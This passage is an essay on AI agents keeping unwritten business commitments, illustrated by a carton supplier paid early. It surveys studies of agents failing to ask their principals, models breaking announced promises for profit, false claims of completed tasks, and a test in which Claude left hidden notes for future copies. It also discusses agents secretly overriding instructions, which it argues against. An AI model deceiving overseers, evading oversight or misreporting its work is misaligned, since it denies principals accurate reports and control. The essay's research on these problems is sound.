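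The person must also understand why the agent is asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot about to grab an item at high speed. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. By her estimate, the grab's expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. The robot can see that the shelf is damaged, but it expects her to approve anyway, so it grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls. If she knew that the robot asked only when it had seen damage, she would stop it whenever it asked.

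A controller who thinks that 5% of early payments reflect commitments is in the same position as the operator, because on those odds paying later gains £2,500. He will approve payment on day 30 unless he knows that the agent raises only the suspicious cases. If the agent asks about every supplier, he can't infer from being asked that a case is suspicious.

### Whether agents ask at the right moments

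Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the carton agent's job in *From Questions to Decisions*. They gave models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses, with facts missing from the records. Some of the missing facts were unwritten standing rules that staff knew, such as a van holding only 60 crates. A simulated operator knew these facts but answered only questions about specific things, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed none of them.

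A solver calculated the value of each missing fact from how badly the safest possible plan could still turn out without it. Some facts that sounded important weren't worth asking about. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup reduced the profit but left the best recipe the same, while the price of maltose changed the recipe. Many of the useful facts had a counterpart that sounded just as important but didn't affect the plan.

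GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it was given every fact. When it had to ask for facts, its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks, and the other three models failed in 79% to 98%. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered useful facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the useless facts paired with them. On the 17 larger tasks where the solver could prove which plan was best, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

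Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, even though they had the facts in front of them. A manager might reply "No, not that supplier", for example, and the agent would still have to find out why. An ordinary simulated user left the fact out only 7% of the time, so tests that rely on simulated users may make asking look easier than it is.

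In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary details from each of 300 database and software tasks and let agents ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within three attempts on 90.7% of the database tasks when it had full information, but on only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 dropped from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the software tasks, no model got above 9.4%.

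The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, but in 45% of one class of failures it identified that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding questions about real gaps and penalizing irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and what it learned on databases carried over to software.

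Newer models still ask too little. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left details out of their requests, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% were about something the user had already said. Users could also give unhelpful answers to good questions. When one agent asked which year the user meant, all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024.

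DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how sure a model has to be before it acts. They told eight older models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, needed about 91%. In the carton payments example, a model with a 53% threshold would pay late even with a 47% chance that a commitment existed, for an expected loss of about £10,000. Firms can't guess this threshold from a model's size or maker, so they have to measure it.

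Instructions can move the threshold. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, and gave it more time to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model they trained to do the cost calculation got almost every case right. But when they stopped giving it the accuracy of its predictions, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%. The carton agent would always lack that figure, because nobody can tell it the value of p.

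Sometimes the agent should ask its principal before it starts. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to trade books for them. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the agents closed deals without asking their owners for approval.

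### Whom to ask

In the carton example, the manager, the retired buyer and the supplier each know something different.

| Person | What they can supply | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The controller or purchasing manager | A decision, and reasons the agent can't see | May never have heard of the arrangement, or may gain by denying it |
| The retired buyer | What he and the supplier said, and why he paid early | May not answer or remember, and can no longer decide anything for the firm |
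| The supplier | Whether she relied on the money | Gains by saying yes, and learns that the food maker isn't sure |

The agent should usually ask the retired buyer first, because he is the most likely to know whether a commitment was made and the agent can call him without revealing anything to the supplier. It should then go to the manager with what the buyer said. If it asked only the manager, it might get a confident "no" from someone who was never told about the commitment.

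The supplier is the most delicate of the three. Asking her "Do we have an unwritten arrangement?" invites her to describe one that favors her. The agent can learn nearly as much by asking about her needs: "We expect to pay by the 10th this January, as usual. If that ever had to change, how much notice would you need?" If she says she'd need three months to arrange a loan, she was relying on the money. If she says it makes no difference, that suggests she wasn't. The message must be true, so the agent needs permission to pay by the 10th before sending it.

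An agent can also be too wary of false claims. Suppose the food maker asked all 300 of its suppliers about early payment, the 30 with real arrangements said so, and 27 of the other 270 invented one. Almost half the claims would be false. If the food maker believed them all, it could still pay the remaining 243 suppliers later and save £972,000, or £912,000 after spending £60,000 on asking. Paying all 300 on day 30 would leave it only £300,000 ahead. Believing every claim is worthwhile here because a false claim to early payment costs just £4,000. A false claim to a surcharge or a guaranteed order could cost far more, so the agent shouldn't accept those as readily.

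### Ways to wait

While the agent waits for an answer, it can usually take a holding action that keeps both options open at a small cost. For the cartons, it could naturally pay early for one more winter. That would lose the food maker at most £4,000 if there turns out to be no commitment, and if there is one, it would avoid starting a quarrel that might continue even after the money arrives.

Paying early goes against the instruction to use the full 30 days, so the agent needs permission for that as well. The simplest way is for the controller to allow it in advance, perhaps by letting the agent delay any change to an old practice by one cycle if the delay costs less than £5,000 and the agent reports it the same day. Without such a rule, the agent should ask in October. It doesn't have to choose between paying on day 9 and day 30 until the ninth day after the invoice, so asking then leaves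 everyone time to think.

A holding action is meant to leave the decision open, but it can also strengthen the commitment. If the food maker pays early for a ninth winter, the supplier has one more reason to expect early payment in the tenth. The agent can limit this by telling her that the food maker is paying early this year while it reviews its terms, if the controller is willing to say so. The agent should also set a date for the decision, because otherwise the food maker could keep paying early for years without anyone choosing to.

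Some commitments leave less time to decide. If the supplier's press breaks down and the food maker has five days of cartons left, waiting two weeks would stop production. The agent could ask a rival supplier to reserve capacity without placing an order. Meanwhile, it could get a decision from someone who knows about the promise made in the car park.

### When the principal orders a breach

Suppose the controller reads the agent's report, accepts that the supplier has relied on early payment for eight years, and replies, "Pay on day 30 anyway." More information won't help now. The agent can obey, object and then obey, or refuse.

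The main argument for obeying after an objection is that the controller answers for the decision and can be questioned or dismissed if he is wrong. He may also know things the agent doesn't, such as that the bank requires the firm to hold more cash in January, and the agent may have misread the arrangement. If the agent refused whenever it believed that an outsider had relied on something, anyone who could persuade it of this could control the firm's payments, as Claudius's customers did with very weak stories.

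However, the supplier trusted the old buyer partly because he would have resisted such an order. Reluctance like his protects people in cases where no court would. An agent that objects politely once and then carries out every breach removes that protection from all of a firm's accounts at once. The firm also loses the trust that Shleifer and Summers thought valuable to shareholders. If suppliers learn that the food maker's agent will drop any understanding on request, they will want written terms or higher prices.

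The case for obeying the controller is stronger when the harm is modest and the supplier gets fair warning. He is entitled to end the arrangement, so the agent should tell him that ending it abruptly could cost £26,000 a year, suggest giving notice, and then do as he decides. It should refuse to help deceive the supplier, because that goes beyond deciding when to pay her. It would be deceiving her if it blamed the late payment on a computer fault, or kept requesting free rush orders as though nothing had changed.

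The promise about the broken press is harder because the owner relied on it when she let her insurance lapse. If the controller decides to abandon that promise and tells the agent to keep quiet until the press fails, the agent would be helping to leave her exposed to a loss she could still insure against. It should decline and hand the account to a person, but it isn't entitled to block the controller, who can still deal with her himself.

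A firm could also send such disputes to someone with no stake in the savings. The food maker, for example, could name a person outside the payments team. That person would act like the outside judge in the contracts Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, which deliberately leave gaps for the judge to fill once more is known.

### What the developers' rules require

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them. It may follow an employer's reasonable policies while disagreeing with them, and should raise its concerns openly. Other parties, such as a supplier in a negotiation, can't give it orders, and it doesn't represent their interests. But it should be honest and considerate toward them, and shouldn't harm or deceive them on its principal's behalf.

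OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under its late-2025 versions, a model should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. As an agent, it should stay within an agreed scope, control side effects, and pursue no goals beyond those its instructions imply. Emails and documents from outsiders have no authority over it by default, though it can use them as information.

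Both sets of rules support asking the controller whether he meant "use the full 30 days" to cover a supplier who depends on early payment. Once he confirms that he did, both mostly support following the instruction. Anthropic's rule against harming third parties protects the supplier somewhat more, but neither document settles how much an unwritten commitment should count against a clear and lawful order.

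*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about AI agents that negotiate for people. The company reportedly wants to know how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome for both sides. One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check back during a negotiation and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The company declined to comment.

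A signed mandate would suit the carton agent. It could state how much the agent may spend on honoring suspected commitments, who decides disputed cases, and what the agent will refuse to do. The rules for lawyers are a model for these refusals. American lawyers generally may not tell the other side a material lie, even if the client wants them to, and a lawyer who can't accept a client's instructions can often withdraw.

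### Keeping faith in secret

The agent could also tell the controller that it is paying the supplier on day 30 while still paying on day nine. This may look like the kindest option, since the supplier would get her money and the food maker would keep its free rush orders. If the agent had judged the arrangement correctly, the firm would also be better off.

Hiding the choice would still be a serious failure, because the controller would base his cash planning on false information and nobody could correct the agent if it had misjudged the arrangement. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models an agent choosing between acting and asking, the human can't override the agent once it has chosen to act, so safety depends on the agent being willing to ask. An agent that hides its choice also prevents the person from stepping in afterward.

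Secrecy is bad for the supplier too. Each early payment encourages her to rely on a commitment that the firm believes it has ended, and the payments would stop without warning once someone replaced the agent or audited the account. If the agent secretly paid 30 suppliers early, the controller would eventually find £120,000 a year in costs that he had forbidden, and would have good reason to doubt the agent's other reports. If the agent had refused openly, he could have overruled it, paid the invoice himself or changed his mind.

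## Keeping a commitment over time

Suppose that in the carton case the retired buyer confirmed the arrangement, the controller decided to keep it, and in June the agent told the supplier that the food maker would pay by 10 January, as usual. The agent still has to make that payment seven months and thousands of messages later. It may turn out to have no way to pay, it may forget, or it may calculate in January that paying late is more profitable. The supplier isn't paid on time in any of these cases, but each needs a different fix.

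### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user next writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that an agent has no means to carry out. The agent may lack the right tool, may not be running when the time comes, or may be promising on behalf of someone it can't instruct, as in "A colleague will call you back". Anyone who knows the agent's tools can spot such a promise immediately, without waiting to see whether it is broken.

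The researchers tested four small, downloadable models in five setups, using 293 requests for some later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. One setup had no tools, and one had only basics such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. A reply failed if it promised something impossible, claimed to have done something the model hadn't done, or promised something possible without using the tool needed to do it.

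The small models failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run again. In roughly a fifth of those failures, the model claimed to have finished already, with replies such as "Done! I've set a reminder". A scheduler cut the failure rate to 14.8%, but a memory tool cut it only to 28.8%, partly because models said they had saved a preference when they hadn't. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies with no tools, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every model's replies, including its own.

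The 45.9% is probably somewhat high. The automatic checker flagged some replies that human readers judged to be honest refusals, and correcting for this gives a lower bound of 31.5%. The researchers also wrote just over half the requests themselves. On requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands, the small models failed about 26% of the time.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the small models. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and its last column covers refusals of requests the model could have met.

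| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling the model the facts adds almost no overhead, but it helps only where the honest answer is no. Rewriting works best, but it requires checking every reply and redrafting 29% of them, and the rewritten reply still only admits that there will be no reminder. None of the fixes got the models to use the scheduler for every promise they made.

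The carton agent should schedule the January payment in the food maker's payment system before it writes to the supplier. If it writes "Yes, by the 10th" with nothing scheduled, she may turn down a winter loan because of that promise, and would have been better off with a refusal. The firm should also check the date in the system, since the experiment tested only whether a model called the right kind of tool, and a model can call the right tool with the wrong date.

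### Remembering at the right moment

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right time without a prompt. Language models are much worse at this than at answering questions about the past. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example based on the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who once left his cello in the trunk of a taxi. A user mentions putting a cello in the trunk, talks about other things for a while, and then says they've arrived. The model should then remind them about the cello.

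In tests of this sort, GPT-4.1 spoke up 57.4% of the time if the user had mentioned the fact in passing, and every time if the user had asked for a warning. Those figures dropped to 25.0% and 60.2% when the user's last message also contained an unrelated request. As conversations grew longer, GPT-4o's rate of unprompted reminders fell from over 90% to under 40%, although it could still answer at least 98% of direct questions about such facts in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Stronger reasoning helps, but it can come with needless warnings. GPT-5.2 on its highest setting caught 98% of the cases, but it kept quiet only 44% of the time when the user had already dealt with the problem, so a purchasing manager would soon learn to ignore it.

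People mention unwritten commitments in passing, if at all, so an agent that works one out should flag it for itself as an explicit task.

A flag isn't always enough, though. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) ran eight models through a simulated week with 81 deferred tasks scattered through ordinary activities. GPT-5.4 did best, with 79.1% on a score that penalizes both missed tasks and actions that weren't due. The study also tested various aids, but with each one the models completed, on average, no more than half of the tasks announced on an earlier day and no more than half of those that someone had since changed. A running to-do list cut the number of actions that weren't due from 199 to 134 across the eight models, but it also cut the share of earlier-day tasks they completed from 44.6% to 37.5%. Automatic nudges every 30 simulated minutes raised the number of actions that weren't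 due to 489.

A more promising design stores intentions apart from other memories. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each pending intention its own entry, which records its goal, any condition for acting, the messages that support it, and whether it happens once or recurs. When something new arrives, the model decides whether to act, look for a missing fact or wait. On PM-Bench, this cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed from 57% to 25% and also reduced its false alarms. The recurrence field would matter in the carton case, because an agent that recorded early payment as a one-off would pay early in January and then delete the entry. Bei and colleagues also point out that taking an action doesn't prove it worked, so the agent should confirm that the money reached the supplier's bank.

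Most of these models already have stronger successors. An ordinary calendar can handle "pay by 10 January", but the promise the old buyer made in the car park is harder because it has no date. The agent must recognize when the press breaks down, perhaps from an email about a late delivery that doesn't mention the promise. PM-Bench includes tasks like this, where the agent sees the cue only if it checks its messages or another source besides the clock unprompted. The models averaged no more than 17% on those tasks in any setup.

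### Breaking a promise because it pays

An agent with a scheduler and a perfect memory can still decide to break a commitment. Two experiments have used games to test whether models keep their word when breaking it is profitable. In a game of this kind, five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2, while an expensive one gives $10 and costs $8. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gains $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80 ($10 minus a fifth of the $16 bill), and the others gain only $1.80 each. If everyone switches, each gains $2.

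Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models through six games of this type, each played once. They told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked what it would do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when departing would benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense. Some departures were generous, such as catching fewer fish than announced to save a shared lake.

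When they broke a promise, most models usually didn't acknowledge it in the reasoning they gave. Shi and colleagues interpret this as payoff-seeking without reflection. The evidence for that is weak, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and a model may notice more than it writes down. The researchers also assigned the promises instead of letting the models choose them, and told the models to maximize their payout.

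The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (2026), by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, chose an action, and rated how much it trusted the others. How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but it did so 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken promises, over 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan.

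Repetition helped in some games. When all the diners were copies of Claude, every agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. Copies of GPT-5.2 kept breaking theirs at least 90% of the time. But agents can become more honest without cooperating more. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, yet each still earned $2. Similarly, a carton supplier could come to trust an agent that always warns her it will pay on day 30, and still be short of cash.

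In mixed groups, the models also treated announcements differently. Llama tended to order the cheap dish if the others said they would, as though the announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as nonbinding. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62, and the gap didn't close over ten rounds. If two firms use agents from different vendors, one agent could similarly treat a message like "We expect to pay by the 10th" as a commitment while the other does not.

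Shi and colleagues warn, with good reason, against treating their rates as estimates for deployed systems. A broken announcement carried no penalty beyond the game, no player could leave for a better partner, and nobody had built a factory schedule around the outcome. A supplier can impose penalties, switch partners, and plan production around a commitment.

Still, the games resemble the carton agent's position in one respect. The agent has an instruction to save money and records that assign no cost to breaking the promise. Based on that information alone, its decision looks much like the one at a dinner with strangers. A controller who gives the agent only a savings target sets up a similar game. It would be safer to make the promise a limit on how the agent can save money than to let the agent weigh it against the £4,000.

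### What an agent has to lose

A relational contract needs parties with something to lose. The old buyer had a job, a reputation in the trade and a supplier who would phone him. An AI agent doesn't keep the £4,000, and it's hard to say what its equivalents of the buyer's stakes are. The firm can delete the agent, but it isn't clear that deletion is a loss to it, and an identical copy can be at work the next morning.

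*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyzes the case where this matters most, an agent that sells services under a name it can abandon. A good reputation brings the agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also means it holds more of other people's money. The paper models these two opposing effects.

Let v be the money customers entrust to the agent each period, which grows with its reputation. An honest agent earns a fee f on each pound. A dishonest one takes a share θ of a single period's money, loses its reputation and starts again under a new name. Let β be the discount factor, the value today of a pound next period. In the simplest version, reputation changes very slowly and the agent puts up no deposit. Honest work is then worth f × v / (1 − β). Cheating is worth θ × v plus some fixed amount K, which is what the new identity will earn less the cost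 of setting it up. The temptation to cheat is the difference:

temptation = θ × v + K − f × v / (1 − β).

It grows with reputation whenever

θ > f / (1 − β).

Suppose the food maker hires an outside agent to buy its cartons, without knowing who controls it. The agent handles £100,000 a month, keeps 6% as its fee and could vanish with 70% of one month's money. It values a pound next month at 90p today, so its honest fees of £6,000 a month are worth £60,000. Stealing brings in £70,000, but setting up a new identity costs £15,000 more than that identity will earn, which leaves £55,000. The agent therefore stays honest. Its good record then attracts other customers, and its volume doubles. Honest work is now worth £120,000 and stealing £125,000, so the agent's better reputation has led it to steal. If it were more patient, with β at 0.95, the right-hand side of the condition would be 1.2. An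 agent can't steal more than 100% of the money it holds, so a better reputation would always strengthen that agent's case for honesty.

A deposit can make stealing less profitable than honest work again. If the agent had to deposit 20% of the money it handles and lost the deposit for stealing, it would keep only 50p of each pound it stole, less than the 60p its honest fees are worth. But deposits tie up capital, which makes honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues show that agents in their model put less effort into their service as the required deposit rises. In their simulations, agents generally cheated in fewer situations when misconduct forced them to start from nothing than when they kept part of their old record.

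The model assumes a selfish agent and uses no data from real agents. Its simple condition also weakens when reputations change quickly. The model describes open markets where anyone can create an agent without saying who owns it. It doesn't fit the food maker's own payments agent, because the supplier knows whose agent that is.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss how institutions could give agents something to lose, or tie them to someone who has something to lose. One option is to register every agent to an identified person or organization that answers for its actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and users may have little control over an agent with instructions as broad as "go make $1 million". Another option is to treat agents like corporations, which can sue, be sued and own assets that a court can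 seize. Either way, somebody would have to keep records of agents' conduct and decide whether one accidental breach should count against an agent permanently. Hadfield and Koh mostly pose these as open questions for economists. They also suggest that agents, unlike people, might read each other's source code and cooperate because each can see what the other will do. That could replace reputation between two pieces of software, but a carton maker can't inspect the food maker's agent that way.

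### Why the firm's reputation may be enough

A simpler answer for most businesses is that an agent needs no reputation of its own, any more than a payroll clerk does, because the firm has one and will choose, instruct and correct its agent to protect it. The supplier dealt with the old buyer as the food maker's representative, so if he had paid late, the food maker would have lost its free rush orders. When software pays the invoices, the firm likewise bears the consequences, in business and usually in court.

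This is mostly right, but it assumes that the firm's interest influences the agent. It influences employees in several ways, including through a manager's temper, a bonus and the embarrassment of meeting the supplier at a trade fair. Some of these work even when the manager has never heard of the arrangement. The firm's interest can influence an agent only through its training, instructions and records. If nobody at the food maker knows what the early payments are for, the threat of losing the rush orders can't influence anyone.

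The threat is also weaker when the other side is small. A big retailer can disappoint a supplier with ten employees and hardly notice the consequences.

Using copies of one agent has mixed effects on whether a firm keeps its commitments. Hadfield and Koh note that copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so a single fault could break commitments to many of a firm's suppliers in the same week. But what one supplier learns about an agent is also good evidence of how its copies will treat other suppliers. If suppliers talk to each other, as Macaulay's purchasing agents did, a firm with one agent handling 300 accounts has more at stake in each account than a firm with a dozen buyers of varying character.

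### Whether good training makes threats unnecessary

An agent that developers have trained to keep its word may do so even when it has nothing to lose by breaking it. Many people keep promises without thinking about the consequences, and an agent has fewer temptations than they do because it has no mortgage to pay and earns no commission. A trained disposition would also work where a relational contract fails. If the food maker planned to close its factory in March, it would have no future rush orders to protect, so in January it would benefit from paying late. An agent that simply kept promises would still pay on time, unless someone overruled it.

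The experiments give this view limited support. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another, which doesn't look like a fixed disposition to keep its word. But the prompts told it to maximize its outcome, and it may have treated the announcements as moves in a game, as a poker player treats a bluff. None of these studies tested a model trained specifically to keep business promises, so we don't know how reliably such a model would keep them when given a savings target.

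Even if the agent were perfectly reliable, the supplier would still face the credibility problem. She can't observe its training. She can see that the agent has paid on time for three winters, but an agent that keeps its word only while doing so benefits it would have the same record. The controller can also still order a breach, and the agent's good character can't prevent that.

An agent probably doesn't need anything of its own to lose if an identifiable firm behind it has something to lose, knows what the agent has promised, and can correct it. Good training reduces how often the firm has to step in. If no such firm backs the agent, a counterparty would be unwise to rely on the agent's record alone and should ask for a deposit or keep the sums small.

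### When the model or the vendor changes

When a human buyer retires, there is usually a notice period, but a vendor can update an AI agent's model overnight without the supplier knowing. The food maker still owes the supplier the same commitment, whatever software it uses, but the update can change the agent's ability and inclination to keep it.

An agent may lose the means to keep a promise when the firm changes systems. If the old system had a scheduler and the new one doesn't, then by December the agent can no longer keep a promise it made honestly in June. The old vendor's system may also hold the agent's scheduled tasks and memories, which the firm may lose when the contract ends. Dates that matter to a supplier are safer in the firm's own payment system, which the agent can read and which will remain after the agent is replaced.

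Changing the model may also change an agent's behavior, even if every record survives. Liu and Gabriel found that the same to-do list raised Llama 3.3's score from 64.4% to 72.5% and lowered Mistral Large's from 75.3% to 66.7%. A firm that had tuned its reminders to one model could therefore get worse results by using them unchanged with another. Models also differ in how sure they must be before acting without asking, and in whether they treat an announcement as binding. A new agent might read its predecessor's message to the supplier as a forecast rather than a commitment.

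The firm can question an old agent more easily than the retired buyer, because it can often keep the agent running for a while with its memory intact. It should ask about each account before the vendor withdraws the model, because what the agent learned about the suppliers is in its stored notes and conversations, which a fresh copy of the model won't have. A successor needs notes, and people at the firm should be able to read them so that they can correct any mistaken promises. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

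Before switching, the firm can confirm that the new system has a way to keep each open promise. The January payment is easy to carry over, but the promise about the press may not come due for ten years. The food maker could change vendors several times by then, and could lose track of the promise each time.

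## Writing commitments down without damaging them

The old buyer's promise about the press is much more likely to outlast several vendors if somebody writes it down. An agent can read a written commitment on its first day, and people can correct it. The ledger that Wei and colleagues tested also made most agents far less likely to carry out promises they had been released from. Writing also lets two sides compare what they think they agreed. If Credit Suisse and First Boston's bankers had each written one sentence about how bonuses worked, they might have discovered their disagreement in the first year instead of the third.

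But some understandings work partly because nobody has written them down, so recording them can change them. The effect depends largely on who reads the record. A private note in the food maker's files can't offend a supplier who never sees it, but she can't correct it either. A shared statement lets her correct it, and a contract lets her sue if the food maker breaks it.

### What a note can spoil

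In a lawsuit, each side usually has to hand over relevant documents, including internal ones. A note that reads "We owe the supplier payment by 10 January" would help her argue that the food maker meant to be bound, something Baird could not show about Marks and Spencer. Adding "not legally binding" would make the food maker's intention clearer, though a court would still look at what the two firms did.

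A note can also make a favor look like an obligation. If an agent writes "Supplier provides six free rush orders", its successor may demand the sixth in a year when the supplier can easily manage only five, even though nobody promised a number.

Written records can also expose what people say in confidence. An agent that negotiates carton prices might find in a shared database that the supplier runs short of cash in the winter, and wait until January to demand a discount.

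Even an accurate note may be too narrow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved. An agent with only the note "Pay by 10 January" could similarly pay on the 10th, even after the supplier has told everyone that she must pay her staff on the 5th.

### Experiments on contracts and goodwill

Asking for a promise in writing can also suggest that the asker doubts it. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan that tested whether contracts get in the way of trust. The first player could keep $8 or hand it to a second player, in which case it tripled to $24. The second player could then split the money equally, or keep $20 and return $4. On average, the first player therefore gained by trusting only if the chance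 of an equal split was above 50%.

All the players who learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract handed over the money. After two rounds they learned that the partner had rejected the contract, and only about 40% still did. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% trusted their partner at the start, and that share didn't fall in the third round.

Malhotra and Murnighan think that people credit good behavior to the contract instead of to the partner, so two honest rounds earn the partner little trust once the contract is gone. But a partner who turns down a contract they have just been using also looks suspicious. The experiment is therefore better evidence against withdrawing a written promise than against writing one. If the food maker put early payment into its next contract and removed it from the one after, it might have less goodwill than if it had never mentioned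 it.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studied a milder kind of formality. One player had 120 points and could give some to another player, who received double. Before the giver chose, the receiver could impose a minimum. When the minimum was 5 points, givers gave about 12 on average if it was imposed and about 25 if it was not. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 points did benefit receivers, because the extra points it forced selfish players to give outweighed what the others held back. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new groups of students and mostly found smaller hidden costs, which seldom left receivers worse off for imposing a minimum.

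The effect may also depend on whether one side imposes the terms on the other. Kessler and Leider (2011), in *Norms and Contracting*, had pairs of strangers play four games in which generosity lowered a player's own payoff but raised the pair's total. In one, each player picked a number from 0 to 10, and each unit took 2 points from that player and gave the other player 6. Both started with 20 points, so they would end with 20 each if both picked 0 and 60 each if both picked 10.

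Before the game, the two players could accept an enforceable minimum, an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to do what was best for both, or the two together. Kessler and Leider asked everyone about every contract and then drew one at random, to rule out that only generous people wanted handshakes.

The handshake alone made people substantially more generous in all four games, and adding a minimum often achieved little more. But the minimum did harm in only one game, perhaps because it restricted both players equally. This suggests that the food maker can safely put its own promise in writing, but should be more careful about asking the supplier to do the same.

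*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that trust and enforcement strengthen each other. In its experiment, seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 periods. Employers offered a wage and asked for effort, and workers who accepted could supply as much or as little as they liked. Before trading, employers saw real examples of either trustworthy or untrustworthy behavior by earlier workers.

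When employers could promise one wage and pay another, and nobody could recognize a past partner, starting with more trust made no difference. When wage promises were binding, more initial trust raised the gains from trade for a while. The effect was large and stable only when employers could also remember how each worker had behaved. Trusting employers then offered high wages to workers who had earned them, while distrustful employers never tried this. Better enforcement achieved little where trust was low.

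WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a study outside the laboratory, by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, which also found that formal contracts and trust go together. It's hard to tell from such evidence which came first, since firms that already trust each other may write their contracts more carefully.

Lumineau (2017) argues that the conflicting findings may be compatible, because each camp has looked at only part of the issue. One plausible reason is that clauses serve different purposes. A penalty for lateness is meant to control the other side, while a clause naming the person to phone about a late delivery helps both sides coordinate. A record of the carton understanding should mostly help the two sides coordinate.

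### Writing down aims and principles

Some firms put much of their relationship into a contract. They write down shared aims and some principles for handling surprises, along with ordinary terms such as prices and limits on liability. The lawyer David Frydlinger and the economist Oliver Hart call this a formal relational contract in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (2023). The idea grew out of work by Kate Vitasek and others at the University of Tennessee.

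The relationship in their main case began badly. In 2008 the Vancouver Island Health Authority hired South Island Hospitalists, a group of doctors who work only in hospitals. The contract allowed extra paid hours in some circumstances but didn't specify which. As family doctors treated fewer of their own patients in hospital, the hospitalists' workload grew, but the authority didn't pay for more hours. Some hospitalists eventually refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the authority temporarily suspended the privileges of some of them.

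In 2016, after long and hostile negotiations, the two sides tried the new approach. An earlier version of the paper, also titled *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019), sets out the five steps.

1. Build a partnership. Twelve administrators and twelve doctors formed a joint team and agreed to be open about their goals and worries.
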